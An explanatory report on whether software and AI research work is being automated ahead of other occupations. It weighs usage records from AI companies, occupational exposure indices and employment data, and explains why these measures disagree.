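# Evidence that software and research work is being automated ahead of other occupations

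## What it means for one kind of work to be automated first

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the work in many office jobs, such as answering customers and drafting contracts. Automation seems to have gone furthest in software development, where programmers work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input. AI research uses the same skills, since much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, and the leading AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. Many people in the field have concluded that AI is automating software and research work ahead of other occupations.

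The order matters because AI research produces better AI. If AI takes over that research while most other work still depends on people, better systems could arrive faster and then do more of the research themselves before an ordinary office or hospital had changed much. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that discussed this possibility in July 2025. Participants worried about a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously inside a few companies and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems go into use. They broadly agreed that this could happen but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

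*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts the feedback into a model of economic growth. Two loops increase growth: progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns slow growth, because new ideas get harder to find. When the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity (a point at which growth in the model becomes infinite) within six years. The simulation assumes this uneven automation, and whether AI is heading towards anything like it is an empirical question.

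Some researchers expect the opposite order. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, predicts that AI will automate a large share of the general workforce before it can fully take over research and development (R&D). Its main example is the job of a medical scientist. The authors judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the job's 14 tasks, and for only one of the five most important. The rest required laboratory skill, coordination with other people or long stretches of independent work. They argue that an AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too.

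This is a good argument about laboratory science. It is weaker for AI research, which needs far less hands-on laboratory work, and part of it is out of date. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Epoch AI's essay is also about the full automation of research, whereas partial automation might already speed up AI progress. Another of the essay's objections does apply to AI research. Experiments need computer chips, and adding researchers, human or artificial, does not by itself supply them.

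*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also finds a small effect. In all three of its scenarios, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks still limit the pace of research. Anton Korinek is also an author of the explosive-growth model. The two results differ largely because the later model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, which is why the paper describes its figure as a likely lower bound.

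Other kinds of work may also be automated soon after the first. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) contrast "crashing waves", in which AI ability surges over a small set of tasks, with "rising tides", in which it improves more steadily across many. Their preliminary evidence, from more than 17,000 evaluations by workers on over 3,000 text-based tasks, shows little sign of crashing waves. If AI improves steadily across many tasks, programming can still be automated before accounting, but with less time in between.

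### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Economists who study automation usually ask whether a machine can do particular tasks, such as fixing a bug or drafting a contract, rather than a whole job. They treat an occupation as a bundle of these tasks. Most take their list of tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of more than 900 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O*NET data. Much of what is known about the order of automation therefore depends on O*NET's categories.

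The entry for software developers on O*NET OnLine contains 17 tasks. Only three are directly about making software: designing and developing systems, modifying existing programs, and developing or directing tests, programming and documentation. Six are about dealing with people, such as consulting customers, conferring with project managers, supervising other technical staff and training users. The other eight mix analysis, planning, reporting and monitoring, from judging whether a design is feasible within its budget to coordinating an installation. So an AI system could write excellent code and still not do most of the tasks on the list. But the list doesn't include hours, so counting tasks doesn't show how much of a developer's time goes to making software. It could be most of the week or very little of it.

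O*NET's task descriptions are also coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the first task listed for the occupation closest to AI researcher is analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does. The paper proposes its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, detailed enough to distinguish monitoring a training run from maintaining a computing cluster.

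Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially, by some stated criterion. If AI could do or speed up eight of the developer's 17 tasks, the occupation's exposure would be 47% on a simple count. Teachers score lower than many office workers on such measures because, in an example from Anthropic's labour-market research, AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom. Exposure counts tasks that AI speeds up as well as tasks that it takes over, so it is not a forecast of job loss.

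Those two outcomes are called automation and augmentation. A task is automated when AI completes it with little or no human work, and augmented when a person does it with AI's help and stays involved throughout. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* illustrates both with a nurse's work. AI may chart a patient's vital signs by itself (automation) and help the nurse draft discharge instructions (augmentation), but it cannot bathe the patient. It may also create new tasks, such as reviewing a care plan that an AI has proposed.

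In practice, there is no sharp line between automation and augmentation. Epoch AI's task list uses a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves the output. Some authors also count augmentation as automation. Toner and colleagues, for example, use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that accelerates the research.

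Usage records show how people divide work with a chatbot. Anthropic sampled conversations with Claude in November 2025 and classed 52% as augmentation and 45% as automation. Augmentation had also led in January, by 55% to 41%, but automation had led in August, by 49% to 47%. These figures describe only the form of the conversation, and someone who hands over a whole task in one message may still check every line of the result.

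Usage share and the automated fraction are also easy to confuse. Usage share is the percentage of an AI service's conversations, messages or tokens (the fragments of text that models process) that falls to one kind of work. In the November sample, computer and mathematical tasks had a usage share of about a third on the Claude chatbot. The automated fraction is how much of a given kind of work AI does without a person, out of all such work done with or without AI. Programming could therefore make up half of a chatbot's usage even if AI did only a twentieth of the world's programming.

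Korinek and colleagues distinguish a task from an instance of it. Reviewing contracts is a task, and one contract review is an instance. AI is adopted instance by instance, so some contracts get an AI review and others do not. Measuring exposure requires only a judgement about the task, but measuring the automated fraction requires a count of instances, weighted by the amount of work in each, which is much harder to obtain.

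### Four senses of "ahead"

One kind of work can be automated ahead of others in terms of capability (AI is more capable at it), use (people use AI more for it), delegation (people let AI do more of it alone) or replacement (AI has replaced more human labour in it).

Capability is what AI systems can do when given the work. Researchers measure it with tests, for instance by estimating a system's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it is predicted to succeed about half the time. Use also depends on price, habit, company rules and whether the work is already done on a computer.

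According to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), delegating work requires confidence in someone's skills and confidence that they will work independently in a way that fits one's intentions. A high test score is evidence of skill, but it is little evidence that a system will keep to those intentions when left alone for a day. Where mistakes are expensive, a company may insist on human review even of work that AI nearly always gets right.

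Whether AI replaces workers also depends on demand. When AI makes a product cheaper to produce, customers may want more of it, and the producer may need as many people as before.

A hypothetical insurance company employs 100 programmers and 100 claims clerks. In tests, AI completes 80% of the programmers' tasks and 40% of the clerks'. The programmers account for 90% of the company's AI use, and AI halves the hours they need to build a new feature. But the company has a long list of features it could never afford before, so it keeps all 100 programmers and builds twice as much. A programmer still reads all code before it goes live, because one bad change could stop every payment. The company also has AI settle the simplest claims, which used to take a quarter of the clerks' hours, and nobody reviews those settlements. Cheaper processing doesn't lead to more claims, so the company now needs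 only 75 clerks and dismisses 25.

Programming leads in AI capability and use, but claims handling leads in delegation and replacement, even though AI is only half as good at it as at programming.

Official US projections show that a forecaster can accept that AI is good at programming and still expect it to displace clerks first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects limited demand and falling employment for procurement clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives, among others. For software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers, the bureau projects growth of 10% between 2025 and 2035, much faster than the average for all occupations. These are forecasts, and AI could prove them wrong.

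### Software engineering, AI research and other research

In discussions of AI automation, "coding and research" groups together three kinds of work that differ greatly in size and in how well anyone can observe them.

Software engineering means designing, writing, testing and maintaining programs for any purpose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts US employment at 155.5 million in May 2025, excluding the self-employed. Software and web developers, programmers and testers made up 2.15 million of that, or 1.4%. Software developers alone numbered 1.69 million, about 1.1%. The wider group of computer and mathematical occupations, which also includes support staff, network administrators and statisticians, numbered 5.26 million, or 3.4%. Studies that compare AI use with employment often use this wider group, which makes programming look like a larger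 share of the workforce than it is.

Toner and colleagues define AI research, or AI R&D, as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. They divide its core tasks by the two main roles at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, keep runs from crashing and build datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Evidence about programming applies fairly well to the engineers' tasks, which are close to ordinary software engineering, but poorly to the scientists' tasks. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own work and reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for.

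No official occupational category matches the people who do AI research. The closest is computer and information research scientists, of whom the May 2025 survey found 37,200, roughly one US employee in 4,200, but it is a poor stand-in. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, the federal government employed 29% of them in 2024 and software publishers just 6%. Many researchers at AI companies are probably counted as software developers or data scientists. Employment data are therefore almost useless for measuring the automation of AI research, and most of the direct evidence has to come from the companies.

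Other research covers the remaining sciences, from biology to economics. Life, physical and social science occupations had 1.47 million employees, or 0.9% of the total. That figure is rough because the group includes foresters and leaves out engineers, some of whom do research. It also leaves out mathematicians, but there are only 2,030 of them. Much of this work involves instruments, specimens or fieldwork, so AI's success at computer tasks is weaker evidence about the whole job than it is in software.

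Taken together, the three official groups come to about 2.4% of US employees. AI could transform all of that work and leave the great majority of jobs untouched for a time, which is why the order could matter so much and yet be hard to see from outside. Each kind of evidence about the order bears on only some of the senses of "ahead":

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | Sense of "ahead" it can address |
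|---|---|---|
| Usage records | What people ask AI to do, and how much of a task they hand over | Use, and delegation in part |
| Exposure estimates | Share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up | Capability, as someone has judged it |
| Tests of AI systems | Success on a fixed set of tasks | Capability |
| Experiments with workers | Time or output with AI and without it | Capability in real use, with a person involved |
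| Company records | Share of work that AI produces, and how much people still review or correct | Use and delegation, inside that company |
| Employment and hiring data | Jobs, vacancies and pay by occupation | Replacement, if researchers can rule out other causes |

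## Records of what people use AI for

Several AI companies use logs of what their customers type to publish figures on how much use goes to each kind of work. Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations with its Claude chatbot in February 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both figures can be right, because the two companies have different customers, count different units and define coding differently.

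### How companies sort conversations without reading them

The companies use a language model to classify conversations so that staff don't have to read private ones. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about each transcript in an anonymised sample, such as whether the person was using it for work, study or personal reasons. It also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, as Handa, Tamkin and colleagues did with more than four million conversations in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper in the series.

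OpenAI uses its own model to classify users' messages and has published the instructions it gives the model. The model labels a user's latest message, with the earlier ones as context, by whether it is likely to be part of someone's job. In the instructions, a request to rewrite a complaint to human resources is an example of work, and a question about whether ice reduces pimples is an example of non-work. Under further instructions, the model labels the topic and whether the user wants information, wants something done or is only expressing a view. OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages a month this way and adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to learn about a particular message.

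In a sample that large, chance shifts a share of 4% by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Misclassification is a bigger problem, because a request for a function that sorts a list looks much the same whether it comes from an employee, a student or a hobbyist. Anthropic's method also assigns occupational tasks to conversations that are unrelated to anyone's job, so questions about sports results affect its estimate of the wages associated with Claude's work.

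Such errors distort small categories most. Suppose a model recognises 95% of programming messages and wrongly labels 2% of all other messages as programming. If programming is really 35% of use, the measured share would be 34.6%. If it is really 4%, the measured share would be 5.7%, which is more than 40% too high.

The companies test their classifiers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues compared theirs with human judgements on a public collection of chatbot conversations. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) sorted users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into developers and others according to their requests, then compared the results with job titles for a small sample of employees. More than 90% of engineers were classified as developers, and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. But engineers and salespeople are easy to tell apart, and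 a financial analyst who writes scripts all day would be harder to classify.

### Chatbots

Coding has been the most common use of the Claude chatbot throughout Anthropic's series, but its share has varied. According to a timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic's new economic primitives reveal who uses Claude for what*, computer and mathematical tasks peaked at 40% of conversations in March 2025. They were about a third in November and 35% in February 2026. Anthropic also reports an 18% fall since August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because it implies an August share of about 43%, above the March peak. The share probably fell somewhat from early 2025 and then stayed roughly level over the winter.

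In November, Anthropic noted that Claude's use was concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding. Use of the chatbot then became more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24% of conversations in November to 19% in February. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to programmers moving to other products and part to a change in the mix of users. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because some students were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The share left for work was about 46% in both months.

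The latest edition, with data from the spring of 2026, sorts conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the largest category at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical output together made up about a sixth of conversations, roughly half the 35% in February. The newer figure also covers Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, but the change of method probably matters more. Someone who asks why a program crashes and gets a written explanation is doing a computer task but receives no code.

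On ChatGPT, writing and practical guidance each made up about 28% of messages in the 2025 study, and information-seeking another 21%. Programming was counted as technical help, along with mathematical calculation and data analysis. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% within a year, but the total number of messages grew more than fivefold over roughly the same year, as work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold from about equal numbers. At that rate, the number of technical messages must have roughly doubled.

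OpenAI now updates these figures in a public dataset called Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but it covers only accounts that individuals manage for themselves and excludes Codex and organisations' accounts. OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, while images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI noted that Codex was probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. The Signals data therefore cannot show whether a low share for programming means that few people use AI for it or that those who do have switched to a better tool.

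Use of other general-purpose chatbots looks more like use of ChatGPT than of Claude. *Working with AI* (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that the most common work activities were creating, processing and communicating information.

### Coding agents and the programming interface

Much of the coding that people no longer do in chatbots now happens in coding agents, or in software that sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). The share of computer and mathematical tasks in Anthropic's API traffic rose by 14% between August 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had grown to a large part of the traffic that the company sampled.

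This move makes the records harder to interpret, because Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls to the model, and Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a separate task. Fixing one bug might produce separate records for reading the code, changing it and testing it. Coding can therefore take up more of the API traffic without any single coding task making up a large share.

Coding agents also change how much people delegate. Anthropic describes API traffic as far more likely than chatbot traffic to consist of complete instructions that need less human involvement. Yet the automated share of API traffic fell between November and February while coding's share of it grew, possibly because programmers who work with Claude Code keep stepping in to correct it, whereas a program that answers billing questions through the API may run unsupervised.

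In its latest edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork. About a third of the difference arose because people use Claude Code for different things, and the rest because they delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. Some of the delegation seen in programming is therefore due to the tool programmers use rather than the work itself.

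People are also giving Codex longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request during the month estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The estimates come from a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data, and they don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

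In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, 17.3% of OpenAI's organisational users used its agent Codex, which generated 63.3% of that group's output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Fewer than 1% of individual users used Codex, and it generated 16.5% of their tokens. Among OpenAI's own staff, it generated 99.8%.

Businesses also use ChatGPT and agents for different purposes. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, drew on more than 10 million messages from business customers. Writing was still the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and system or agent operations together made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Whether these companies appear to use AI mainly for writing or for technical work therefore depends on which product is studied.

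The highest coding share for a whole service comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, 2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Programming rose from 11% of tokens in May 2025 to around 50% in November, according to a chart from the study reproduced by Conffab (2025). OpenRouter's customers are largely people who build software, so their usage tells us little about how office workers in general use AI.

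### Why the counts disagree

Programming's share of recorded AI use can depend heavily on the unit of measurement. In a hypothetical firm with one lawyer and one programmer, the lawyer has 20 short conversations with a chatbot in a day and asks two questions in each, and the answers total 20,000 tokens. The programmer gives a coding agent one job and later one correction, and the agent calls the model 60 times and generates 980,000 tokens. Programming accounts for about 5% of the firm's conversations, 5% of its messages, 60% of its model calls and 98% of its generated tokens.

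These percentages are all correct, but they don't measure how much work the AI did. The lawyer's 40 answers may have saved more time than the programmer's one job. In *From assistance to execution* (2026), OpenAI explains that agents generate more output because they carry out longer tasks in many steps, so their share of tokens reflects both task length and how often people use them.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. In Johnston and colleagues' organisational sample, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their output tokens through Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of the engineers' combined output tokens. The figures differ because many engineers did not use Codex and count as zero in the average, while those who did generated far more tokens than their colleagues. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

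The main counts cover different products and define coding differently:

| Records | Product | Unit | Share of coding or the nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude chatbot | Conversation, by task | 35% (computer and mathematical tasks) |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Claude chatbot and Cowork | Conversation, by output | About a sixth (code and technical work) |
| Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025 | ChatGPT, individual accounts | Message | 4.2% (programming) |
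| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents at business customers | Message | Nearly 75% (coding and system or agent operations) |
| Aubakirova, November 2025 | OpenRouter | Token | Around 50% (programming) |

Personal use partly explains why technical help makes up a smaller share of ChatGPT use than of Claude use. By mid-2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work. Technical help made up 10% of work-related messages, twice its share of all messages. That is still far below Claude's 35%, even though Claude's figure includes personal conversations and coursework.

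Most of what remains probably comes from who the customers are. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their usage. Roughly 30% of them worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees. The survey leaves out infrequent users and does not represent the public, but its mix of occupations fits the usage records well. If about 30% of a company's regular customers work in computing, we would expect a coding share of around a third even if they were no keener on AI than its other customers.

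Coding is over-represented even on ChatGPT, where its share is lowest. Programming accounts for 4.2% of messages, about three times the share of US employees who develop or test software. Technical help accounts for 10% of work messages, about three times the share of US employees in computer and mathematical occupations. These comparisons set worldwide messages against US jobs, and the workforce includes people such as cooks and drivers, who have little reason to use a chatbot at work. Coding's over-representation would be smaller in a comparison with office workers alone.

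### The task is not the user's job

The classifiers label what people ask for, and people often ask for things outside their own occupation, so the share of use that is coding can differ from the share that comes from programmers. Managers were 23% of the respondents in Anthropic's survey and are 7% of US employees, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers may have fewer sessions each than programmers do. Anthropic explains the gap by saying that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, and many respondents named judgement and management among the abilities that AI lacks.

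OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that historically belong to an occupation other than the user's. Most work messages, such as requests to tidy up an email, are not specific to any occupation. Among those that are, 43.5% concerned another occupation's tasks. The share was 75% for designers, 69% for human-resources staff and 56% for legal staff, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. Engineering tasks made up more than 7% of messages from workers in other fields, and troubleshooting computer systems was among the three most common outside tasks in every other group.

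The same thing happens in organisations' accounts. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task to examine how firms were using ChatGPT six months after adopting it. Nearly half of each week's active users did some technical digital work. In a larger sample that included these organisations, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of active users at the average firm. Some users had no usable job title, so the share of technical staff could be higher, but it would have to be several times higher to account for all the technical work.

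The researchers could not see how many engineers each firm employed, so the 11% does not show whether engineers are more or less likely than their colleagues to use ChatGPT. That share would be unremarkable if engineers were a tenth of the workforce. If they were a third, many of them would be using something else, which is quite possible because the study covers only OpenAI's product for organisations and its data came overwhelmingly from ChatGPT, with little from Codex.

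People without coding jobs also use coding agents. In OpenAI's enterprise data, coding made up almost 60% of designers' messages to agents. System and agent operations made up 32% of recruiters' messages and 26% of sales staff's. Some of this is programming that a firm's engineers would otherwise have done, but some is probably software that nobody would have written before, such as a small tool that a recruiter builds to sort applications. Software of the second kind increases coding use without reducing programmers' work.

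Johnston and colleagues report that Codex is growing faster among non-developers, by which they mean people whose requests are mostly not about software. This definition counts a designer who uses Codex mainly to write code as a developer, but excludes a software engineer who uses it mainly to draft documents. Their figures for engineers and lawyers use job titles instead.

### Whether coding leads only because programmers came first

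Programmers were among the first people to use AI at work, so coding's lead in AI use may be temporary. If early adoption fully explains the lead, it should shrink as people in other occupations start using AI.

Anthropic has some evidence that software work's lead in AI use is shrinking. It assigns each task the average hourly pay of the US workers who do it. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average for tasks on the Claude chatbot fell from $49.30 to $47.90. Anthropic considers this consistent with an adoption curve in which early users favour high-value work such as coding and later users bring a much wider range of tasks. Differences between old and new users also fit this explanation. The requests whose users had been on Claude longest included AI research and managing versions of code, while those whose users were newest included writing haikus and checking sports scores.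 The latest edition of Anthropic's report also found that the most recent users brought lower-wage tasks.

The fall in the chatbot's average wage is a weak test, however. It is less than 3%, and Anthropic attributes it mostly to more simple factual questions and to coding moving from the chatbot to the API. A programmer who switches from the chatbot to Claude Code lowers the chatbot's average wage without coding less. On the API, the average value of tasks has risen since Anthropic's first report. A better test would combine the two products and exclude personal use.

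The comparison of old and new users also has a problem, because most people who signed up a year ago and found Claude useless have stopped using it and are missing from the data. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues followed groups of ChatGPT users over time and found that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use came from existing users changing their habits. At least some of the broadening would therefore have happened without new users.

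OpenAI's staff are a better test of early adoption because they all have the same tools with no limits on use. In January 2026, its engineers generated more than half of their AI output through Codex, while legal and recruiting staff generated almost none. The share for legal and recruiting staff reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month. By June, Codex accounted for more than 90% of use in almost all departments, so the engineers' lead lasted only months, at least in choice of tool.

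OpenAI is an extreme case because it ran training sessions and pushed staff to use Codex, and few law firms promote AI tools that way. The figures also measure which AI tool people used, not how much of their work it did. Every department at OpenAI uses Codex, and its staff used it for research and business tasks more than outside users did, but software production was still the most common use in all three groups of users.

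The number of legal staff at OpenAI's business customers who used Codex each week grew 108-fold between February and the summer of 2026. It grew 41-fold in sales and recruiting and fivefold among engineers. The gap in user numbers between engineers and other professions may still have widened, because multiples can be large when the starting number is small. If a firm had ten lawyers and 1,000 engineers using Codex in February, growth at these rates would add 1,070 lawyers and 4,000 engineers.

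Programming's share of tokens in OpenRouter's records more than quadrupled in six months of 2025, well after programmers had started using AI, which is the opposite of what the early-adopter account predicts. Much of the rise could have come from agents that use more tokens on each task, but it is unlikely to have come from programmers adopting AI late.

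## Estimates of which occupations are most exposed

Usage records depend heavily on who has taken up AI so far. Researchers try to avoid this problem by estimating exposure, which in principle doesn't depend on whether anyone in an occupation uses AI yet. Software work ranks near the top on the main measures, but customer service and much clerical work rank close behind or ahead of it, and the rankings of scientists and mathematicians vary widely.

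### Rating tasks by how much time AI could save

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced one of the most widely used sets of exposure scores. They took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 more general work activities from O*NET. For each, they asked whether access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality of the result. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. The raters chose among three main categories:

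- **E0, no exposure:** an LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone can at least halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone isn't enough, but software built on top of an LLM could halve the time.

The 50% threshold is strict, and Eloundou and colleagues call it somewhat arbitrary. A tool that cut an hour-long task to 35 minutes would not meet it.

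Three scores combine the ratings. The lowest, α, is the share of an occupation's tasks rated E1. The highest, ζ, is the share rated E1 or E2. The preferred score, β, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half weight, because someone still has to build the extra software.

The 17 O*NET tasks for software developers illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a rater gives E1 to the three tasks about making software and to one about writing reports. The rater gives E2 to the other seven analysis and planning tasks and to two of the six tasks that involve dealing with people, and E0 to the remaining four. Then α is 4/17, or 24%, β is (4 + 4.5)/17, or 50%, and ζ is 13/17, or 76%. Someone could therefore use the same ratings to describe about a quarter, half or three quarters of the job as exposed.

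In the human ratings, the average occupation scored 14% on α, 30% on β and 46% on ζ. Survey researchers had the highest β score, at 84%, followed by writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists. No software occupation was in the top five on α or β. Fifteen occupations reached 100% on ζ, including mathematicians and web designers. When GPT-4 rated the tasks, mathematicians scored 100% on all three measures, and blockchain engineers came second on β with 97%.

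Software stands out more clearly when the scores are compared with the skills each occupation uses. Eloundou and colleagues took O*NET's ratings of how important each skill is to each occupation and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Among occupations that are alike in other skills, those where programming is most important have β scores 62 percentage points higher than those where it is least important. The same comparison gives scores 47 points higher for writing, 23 points lower for science and 20 points lower for critical thinking.

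These results suggest that software is more exposed than research, but they don't imply that scientists have low exposure. Scientists read and write a lot, which raises their scores, and animal scientists ranked fifth on β. O*NET's science skill also matters in medicine and other hands-on work, so its negative figure is not specific to research. The figure for mathematics rises from −13 points on α to +79 on ζ. The raters evidently thought that chatbots alone were poor at mathematical work but that software built on them could help a lot.

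AI research needs programming, science and critical thinking. In the regression, programming raises β by more than the other two lower it, which places AI research somewhere between software engineering and other science. This is only a rough reading, because none of these scores covers AI researchers as a separate occupation.

### How reliable the ratings are

The human raters were the paper's authors and contractors who had reviewed OpenAI's models. They knew what LLMs could do but had worked in few of the occupations they judged. They also based their ratings on the models of early 2023, before coding agents became common.

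Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes. That is only about 6 percentage points higher than chance. Both put only about 15% of tasks in that category, and labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time.

Exposure scores also vary among newer models. For *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three leading models apply the same rubric to the same tasks. The average exposure score from one model was 3.6 times that from another, and agreement fell as low as 57%. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Michelle Yin compares four models and reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model.

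Disagreement about the average may not change the ranking, since one model might rate everything higher. But with agreement of 57%, some occupations probably do change rank, so a gap of a few points between two of them means little.

### Indices that use other methods

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans link advances in AI to the abilities each occupation requires, such as reading comprehension. Michael Webb compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. If these indices and the rated scores measured the same thing, they should produce similar rankings.

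Rai (2026) found that Webb's scores are almost uncorrelated with Felten's (0.03) and Eloundou's (−0.03), and that Felten's and Eloundou's scores largely reflect how much of a job is cognitive. High scores for programmers on those two indices may therefore reflect little more than the fact that programmers do cognitive work, as accountants and office clerks also do. Webb's index doesn't seem to have this problem, but Rai did not test whether it measures exposure correctly.

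### Observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced observed exposure, a measure that combines the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude. They calculate it in four steps:

1. They take the β ratings and keep the tasks that an LLM could in theory speed up enough, with or without added software.
2. They count a task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use.
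3. They give a covered task full weight if its use is fully automated and half weight if people do it with Claude's help.
4. They average the results across the occupation, weighting each task by the time that workers spend on it.

If Claude automated tasks that take 30% of software developers' time and helped with tasks that take another 20%, their observed exposure would be 30% plus half of 20%, or 40%. This could be true even if only three of their 17 tasks, the ones about making software, were covered.

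Computer programmers had the highest score in Anthropic's results, at 75%. CBS News lists customer service representatives next at 70%, then data entry keyers and medical record specialists at 67%. Market research analysts, sales representatives and financial analysts follow. Software quality assurance analysts are eighth at 52%, and the ninth and tenth are also computer occupations.

Software developers, a far larger occupation than programmers, are not on the top-ten list, so they presumably scored no higher than the tenth occupation's 47%. O*NET's entry for developers includes many tasks that are not about writing code, which could explain much of the gap between the two occupations. The 75% coverage figure for programmers is therefore not a good estimate for everyone who makes software.

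Observed exposure uses evidence of automation, but a task counts as covered once enough people have used Claude for it, even if workers still do most instances of it without AI. A score of 75% for programmers therefore does not mean that AI does three quarters of their work.

Anthropic puts theoretical exposure for computer and mathematical occupations at 94% and observed exposure at 33%. Part of this gap arises because tasks count for only half when people stay involved, so observed exposure would be 50% if people used Claude this way for every task. A score of 33% could therefore mean that covered tasks take up anything from a third to two thirds of working time.

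Office and administrative work has a theoretical exposure score of 90%, compared with 94% for computer and mathematical work. Both scores are so close to 100% that they have little room to rise, so they reveal little about which kind of work AI has improved at more since 2023.

Claude's usage records support the 2023 ratings in one respect, since only 3% of observed use was for tasks that the raters thought an LLM could not speed up enough to count as exposed. But some highly rated tasks had no recorded use. The raters judged the task of authorising drug refills and giving prescription details to pharmacies to be fully exposed, yet Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Rules about who may authorise a prescription could keep AI from doing this task, however capable it becomes.

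### Microsoft's applicability score

*Working with AI* uses conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 to calculate an AI applicability score. The Microsoft researchers match each conversation to any of 332 work activities that many occupations share, such as responding to customers or programming computers, rather than to one occupation's tasks.

An activity counts toward an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot activity. For each activity that qualifies, the researchers multiply three numbers: its importance to the occupation, the share of conversations in which Copilot completes the user's task, and the share in which Copilot can help with at least a moderate part of the activity. For example, an activity with an importance weight of 10% and shares of 86% and 50% adds 0.043 to the score. The researchers calculate one total for what users want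 to achieve and another for what the AI does, then average the two.

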